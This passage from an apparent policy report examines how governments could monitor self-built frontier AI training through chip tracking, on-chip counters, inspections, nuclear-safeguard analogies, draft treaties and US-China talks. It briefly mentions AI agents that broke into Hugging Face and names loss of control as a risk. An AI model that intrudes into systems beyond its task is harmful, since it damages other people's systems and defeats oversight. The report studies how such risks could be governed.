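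Nvidia and other companies argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and perhaps technically impossible. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the technology lobby TechNet called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility study first. An earlier version of the bill gave companies 180 days to comply, although a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. Nvidia also feared losing the trust of foreign customers. The Chinese authorities had already questioned whether its chips were secure, and the company assured buyers that the chips contained no "kill switches".

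The technical objection to monitoring chips has become hard to sustain. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which they can use to show BIS where their chips are. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The commercial objection is stronger, since buyers who dislike American monitoring could turn to Huawei. But few could switch soon, because Huawei can't yet meet demand at home.

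Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling because customers could decline to use it. The new requirement removes that option for neoclouds, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how it will verify locations during audits. The software currently covers just over 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, which includes other makers' chips.

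Neither measure is aimed at self-built AI. The German bank from the earlier examples is not a neocloud, because it doesn't rent out its chips. The Chip Security Act could cover its hardware, and American officials would learn about the cluster from 32,000 chips responding from the same area, but the German authorities would not. The Act would not cover a company that trains in Texas, because it applies only to exported chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, wants to tag "any chip that leaves the United States".

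### Recording and limiting what chips do

To check training, an authority needs information about the work the hardware is doing, which location checks don't provide. Ansari sorts the technology for this into four grades of readiness (currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, speculative), which show how much of it is missing.

Workload classification is the only method that is ready. A program uses data on power use, network traffic and chip activity to infer whether the chips are training a model. In tests on data from a supercomputing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, such programs identified AI training across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The users in these tests were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically measured how well the programs perform when users do. A private builder would also have to supply the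 data, because there is no cloud company to collect them.

An operation counter on the chip would be more precise. The H100 already counts its operations, but engineers added those counters to find faults, and the data could be manipulated. Researchers have proposed two more secure designs, though neither exists as a working prototype. One would place a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. The other would spread about 10,000 security circuits over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

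A counter measures the amount of computing but not its purpose. Attestation would let a builder prove particular facts about a run, for example that it stayed below 10^26 FLOP, without revealing the model or the data. The H100 has a protected area that can attest to the software on a single chip. The systems Ansari reviewed could not yet do this for many chips working together, so they are of little use for a cluster of 32,000 chips.

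An inspector could also check training using the builder's records. The builder would save copies of the weights at intervals, along with a list of the data used in each interval. The inspector would pick a few intervals, repeat the training and compare the results with the saved weights. Repeating 1% of the run in the worked example would occupy all 32,000 chips for almost 22 hours. The inspector and the builder would need a computer they both trusted, since the builder would not want to hand over its weights. Ansari thinks the method is at the research stage.

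Some proposals would limit chips as well as monitor them. Under "offline licensing", a chip needs a new digital licence from time to time and falls to 1% of its normal speed without one. At that speed, the 90-day run would take almost 25 years. Intel already uses a similar principle in processors with features that customers pay to unlock, but a version that a determined owner can't easily bypass still requires research. Another proposal would slow the connections between groups of chips so that they can't form a large cluster. Ansari calls the on-chip version speculative, and it is becoming less useful as developers learn to train with less communication between chips.

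Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years until enough of the new chips were in use. If chipmakers had started in December 2026, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a builder could keep using older chips that lack the mechanisms.

No such device will be completely secure in its owner's hands. Ansari therefore argues that the device should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies, and leave detectable evidence if a state tampers with it. That seems a reasonable standard for a bank or a trading firm, because cheating would save it only a modest fee and risk a large fine.

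### Inspection on site

Inspectors can visit a data centre today without new technology. Ansari puts physical inspection in the highest category of readiness. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades, comparing a country's declarations with satellite images, visiting the sites and using cameras between visits.

At the bank's data centre, an inspector could count the 4,000 servers and compare the total with purchase records and the electricity bill. The inspector could then compare the bank's declared training runs with the amount of computation its chips could have done. If the bank declared runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter and its chips had been busy enough to perform 10^26, it would have to explain the difference. Running finished models for its staff might be a legitimate explanation, and the inspector could check it against the bank's logs.

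It isn't necessary to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips took part in an undeclared run and the inspector picks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the chips were used for the training, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were used, the inspector would need to sample about 300 for a similar chance. The calculation assumes the inspector knows about all the chips and each keeps a reliable record of its work. No current chip keeps records reliable enough for an inspection, so for now the inspector has to rely on the builder's own logs and interviews with its staff.

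The most demanding kind of audit would combine visits at short notice, laboratory tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. Ansari cites audit researchers who say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Ordinary inspections take a lot of labour and show only what is happening on the day. The permanent assessors proposed in the FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem, but only at the largest developers.

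Inspectors also need a legal right to enter. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the Environmental Protection Agency could photograph a Dow Chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. But in 1978 it had held that workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. They can get one by showing that the site was chosen under a neutral inspection plan, even if they don't suspect an offence. A law on frontier AI could work the same way, with inspectors using satellite images and power records to choose sites and a judge approving each visit.

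### Which checks depend on the chip maker

Several of these mechanisms work only if the chipmaker builds them in, keeps the keys or shares its records. This is no obstacle when the builder buys its chips from Nvidia, but a builder that designs its own would be installing the device meant to monitor it.

| Mechanism | Readiness (Ansari) | Tests so far | Needs the chip maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Near-term | Demonstration on H100s | Yes |
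| Chip registry | Near-term | Nvidia's software covers over 100,000 chips | Yes, or the foundry |
| Workload classification | Ready if the owner cooperates | 95% accuracy with honest users | No |
| Operation counter on the chip | Research | No prototype | Yes |
| Attestation of a training run | Research | Single chips only | Yes |
| Training records | Research | Early protocols | Yes, if the chip keeps them |
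| Licences and off-switches | Research | Similar commercial feature from Intel | Yes |
| On-site inspection | Ready | Long use in nuclear control | No |

For a chip designer such as Google, the foundry can partly replace the seller as an outside source of information. TSMC knows how many of Google's processors it has made, so a registry could start with its figures. But TSMC does not control the keys or the software on the finished chips. A law could still require Google to build in a counter, but inspectors would have to test samples to make sure it worked.

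A full-chain builder would have no outside seller or foundry, so every mechanism marked "yes" in the table would depend on the builder's own word. Electricity, buildings and people would still provide evidence, which already works well without the chip maker's help. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and data on chips to estimate that Google's Omaha site, which runs on the company's own processors, has the computing power of about 199,000 H100s. The same methods could find a large site full of chips the builder had made itself, but someone would still have to go inside to learn what the builder was training.

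## When the builder is a government

A company can require inspectors to get a warrant, but a judge will usually grant one if the law authorises the inspection. A government that trains its own AI is better protected from inspection because it pays for the training run, owns the site, employs the inspectors and can exempt itself from the law.

### What the laws leave out

The EU's AI Act treats public authorities as providers when they develop AI. A ministry that builds its own system to decide on welfare benefits has much the same duties as a bank that builds one to decide on loans, but each member state decides to what extent its own authorities can be fined.

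Armies and intelligence services are mostly outside the Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that an organisation puts on the market, puts into service or uses "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including a private contractor that runs such a system for an army. According to the recitals, this is because national security remains each member state's responsibility under the EU treaties, and international law is the better place for rules on lethal force.

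The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends its image-recognition system to the police, even for a short time, the Act applies to that use. If a defence ministry used one system both to plan operations and to sort job applications, the Act would apply to the sorting of applications. But the system may well be classified, which would make it hard for outsiders to learn about the second use.

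An army's general-purpose model probably falls outside the Act, because Article 2(3) says that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. One could argue that the Act still covers the model, because the same paragraph excludes systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models.

EU law has made a similar distinction before. In 2020, the Court of Justice ruled that an EU privacy directive applies when a state makes telephone companies keep data for its intelligence services. If the state intercepts the calls itself and places no duty on a company, only national law and human-rights treaties apply. A state could escape some EU rules by doing the work itself. The AI Act's exclusion is broader because it covers the company too.

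American states generally cannot regulate federal agencies. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a post-office driver who had no state driving licence. It later held that this protection extends to federally owned facilities run by a contractor, unless Congress clearly allows state regulation. California therefore probably can't use SB 53 to make Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is in the state, publish a safety framework. A company that trains a model for the Pentagon in its own data centre does not have this protection.

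The states' own agencies are in a less clear position. A public university with several hospitals could easily exceed the $500 million revenue threshold, but courts often read "person" in a statute as excluding the state itself.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public. They exempt organisations that develop and use such AI without offering it to the public, whether they are ministries or companies.

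### What the United States and China build and buy

Neither government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model of its own. American agencies mostly buy models from companies, as the Pentagon did from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. Some run the models on their own machines. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists from the nuclear-weapons laboratories.

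The government owns enough hardware to train a frontier model. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Livermore uses for nuclear-weapons simulations, has 44,544 AMD chips, each with a peak speed of about 0.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, it would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 66 days. That utilisation is optimistic for a machine designed for physics, and the run would delay the weapons simulations. In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced a larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If these are as fast as B200s, they could finish the same run in about 13 days at the same utilisation.

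A month later, President Trump ordered the department to connect its laboratories' computers and data in a project called the Genesis Mission, partly to train models for science. AMD and Nvidia supply the chips, so the government is a chip buyer on the earlier scale of independence, though its suppliers can hardly refuse to sell to it.

China has state-backed laboratories that publish their models. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1, a model for scientific work. It built the model on Alibaba's Qwen and trained it further on 5 trillion tokens, using 28 billion weights per token. The further training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula 6 × P × D, less than a hundredth of the compute in the worked example.

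The Chinese armed forces also use models built by outside companies. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers with links to the army had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama into ChatBIT, a military tool, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. In 2025, Reuters counted a dozen army procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the army wants to use AI to decide faster, so that it can act before its adversaries, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The models that either country trains in secret may be quite different from those its laboratories publish.

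### What still restrains a government at home

The 14,000 B200 chips in the worked example would cost an agency up to $560 million, about half a percent of what the United States spent on intelligence in the 2024 fiscal year. The agency could hide that sum from the public in a classified budget, but it could not lawfully hide it from the congressional committees that approve the budget.

Congress can also attach conditions to the money. Field compared the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence bill in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate's version imposes many reporting duties and restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. One provision withholds travel funds until the defence secretary reports on how the department buys software. Congress could use the same method to make the Pentagon report incidents involving AI it bought or built. It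 is still unclear whether the final bill will require this. An earlier defence act already requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029.

Internal directives cover the army's own systems as well as purchased ones. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive is limited to weapons and expressly excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not have applied to agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, even if an army had built them. The department can also waive the reviews in urgent cases or rewrite the directive, though it has to tell Congress about changes.

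Inspectors general investigate departments from within. The defence secretary can stop an investigation on national-security grounds, but Congress must be told, so a cover-up would require several committees to stay silent. Inspectors general are less independent in practice than in law. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

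Courts can act only when someone brings a case. The public knows a good deal about Claude Gov because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce evidence. An army that trained its own model would have no supplier to sue it. A citizen who suspected that the army was using such a model to watch him would have to show that it had affected him personally. Even then, the government could invoke the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

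China has far fewer of these checks. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party's leaders, and no independent court or legislature can overrule those leaders. Outsiders worried about a Chinese military model, or Chinese officials worried about an American one, therefore have to look for ways states can check each other.

### How nuclear safeguards came to cover home-made material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the problem of self-built technology before. Its inspection agreements under INFCIRC/66, a 1965 document, worked much like supply-chain regulation. When a country bought a reactor, the seller usually insisted on inspections. These covered the reactor, its fuel and the plutonium it produced, much as the American rule of January 2025 covered weights trained on American chips. The agreements did not cover a reactor that the country had built itself and fuelled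 with its own uranium.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 changed the trigger. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and a model agreement published in 1972, INFCIRC/153, set out how. Since then, it has made no difference whether a country bought its uranium or mined it at home. The basic procedure is as follows:

1. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares them to the agency.
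2. Inspectors measure the material at the declared sites. They leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits.
3. They compare the measurements with the accounts and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF).

The formula is:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and has 102 at the end, 3 kilograms are missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb.

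INFCIRC/153 also covers undeclared material, but in practice inspectors mostly checked what the state had declared. Iraq, a member of the treaty since 1969, exploited this. Inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site and elsewhere.

The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and a defector supplied information about hidden equipment. In June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment machines away.

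The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it also declares uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories for parts such as centrifuge rotors. Inspectors can ask to visit other places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal tiny particles of enriched uranium years after they were left there. More than 140 states now apply the protocol, but each had to agree to it.

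The precedent of nuclear safeguards is weakest for the states that lead in AI. The United States and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so they accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. Even states without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from safeguards for some military uses, such as submarine reactors.

### Which steps carry over to AI

| Step in nuclear safeguards | Equivalent for AI | Does it carry over? |
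|---|---|---|
| Declare all nuclear material | Declare all advanced chips | Yes |
| Declare factories for centrifuge parts | Declare chip factories, memory plants and EUV machines | Yes |
| Measure and seal the material | Count the chips and monitor their use | Counting does, but sealed chips are useless |
| Take swabs for traces of past enrichment | Examine power records and chip logs | Partly |
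| Set a fixed danger level (8 kg of plutonium) | Set a compute threshold | Only for a time, because training becomes more efficient |
| Confirm that a state has given up its bombs | Confirm that it has deleted the weights | No |

The accounting formula works for chips. Suppose an army starts the year with 32,000 H100s, buys 2,000, scraps 500 and can show inspectors 33,100 at the end of the year. It should have 33,500, so 400 are missing. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. The duty to declare factories is especially useful against a full-chain builder, because it leaves no sales records.

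Checking how chips are used is much harder than counting them. A power reactor typically needs uranium enriched to less than 5%, so a stock at 90% is itself a strong sign of a weapons programme. But an H100 that translates documents is identical to one that trains a model to attack power grids. Inspectors would have to learn what millions of civilian chips are doing, even though most of the chips' owners have done nothing wrong.

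Small measurement errors also matter. At a reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% could hide the loss of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore relies on cameras and seals as well as accounts. Likewise, in the worked example, an error of 1% in a run of 10^26 FLOP is 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3.

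The biggest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that model weights can be copied. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them, and inspectors confirmed this by comparing its production records with the remaining uranium. If it had trained a forbidden model, it could have deleted the weights in front of the inspectors and kept a copy on a portable drive. Safeguards on AI therefore have to work before or during training.

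### Proposals for verified agreements

The most detailed proposal is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^23 that further train an existing model. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and let inspectors monitor them.

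States would also have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move the chips to monitored sites. The limit is low because even a small cluster can do a lot of computation given enough time. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, but 10^24 would take about five years. Inspectors could demand access to suspected secret sites. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, since this would let builders do more with hidden chips.

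These limits are far stricter than any existing law. They would have prohibited Marin, the open academic run of about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and probably Thomson Reuters' further training of Qwen. MIRI accepts this loss because it thinks continued development is likely to end in human extinction. Readers who think extinction is unlikely will see little reason to give up so many useful models.

Other proposals would regulate large training runs instead of banning them. Ansari summarises a plan by Haydn Belfield for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency would certify national rules on frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This would give importing countries a good reason to join, but it would put little pressure on a country that made its own chips.

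Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers must accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable. Ramiah and colleagues want a "pause button" in the hardware, with caps that stop a chip after a set number of operations. Ansari's survey finds that the mechanisms treaties need most, such as counters and limits on the chips, are also the least mature. Enforcing them also depends on chipmaking staying concentrated, which may not last. If China has its own supply chain before these mechanisms are ready, the United States will no longer be able to install them in most of the world's chips.

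### Secrecy, cheating and political will

Armies will object to inspectors in their data centres, because the same machines may hold war plans and intelligence. Arms control offers a partial answer. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. An inspector could similarly count servers and measure the connections between them without reading any data. This would show how much an army could train but not what it had trained, which might not satisfy a state worried about a rival's cyber weapons. The treaty's history is also discouraging, because inspections stopped in 2020 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

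Cheating would be possible under any of these agreements. A secret site with 10,000 H100s, which Koopmanschap and Barten could not fully rule out, would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. American negotiators in the 1980s argued that verification need not catch every violation, as long as it catches a significant one in time to respond. Nine months may be enough for intelligence agencies or a whistleblower to find the site. But the same chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, so enforcing a strict treaty means finding hidden chips before anyone switches them on. And if training becomes three times as efficient each year, then a year from now the same site could achieve the same result in little more than three months.

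MIRI concedes in its draft that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The nuclear precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because in 1968 the superpowers mainly agreed to restrain other countries, whereas an agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China themselves. At the November meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders, President Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports.

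Barnett and Scher reply that states can prepare now for a halt without committing to one. Governments would first build the necessary laws, institutions and monitoring, which Barnett and Scher call an "off switch", and use them only if they later agreed on the danger. This is easier to defend than an immediate halt, since a government that doubts the risk of extinction may still want to be able to respond to an AI disaster.

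They also consider what happens if states never agree. In a "US National Project", the US government would race to build advanced AI itself and seek control over its development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse by outsiders as low in that case, but the risks of war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule as high. Alternatively, states might deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival projects. That works only if a project's security keeps out criminals but still lets a rival government see and damage the project, which is a very narrow range to rely on.

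### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and China have so far agreed to talk. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and that the talks left out chip export controls. Five days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include the dialogue and the channel, though the American text uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence". The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's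 Greek news article *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange would cover models released as products better than models their makers never release.

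Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

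Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but less well documented. It concerns how armies use AI and does not limit which AI systems they may train.

The planned US-China incident channel could become useful sooner. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. He adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no such federal law yet. If the eventual rules cover only companies, an accident in a military laboratory might reach the channel only if the army chose to report it.

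The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published any results by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.
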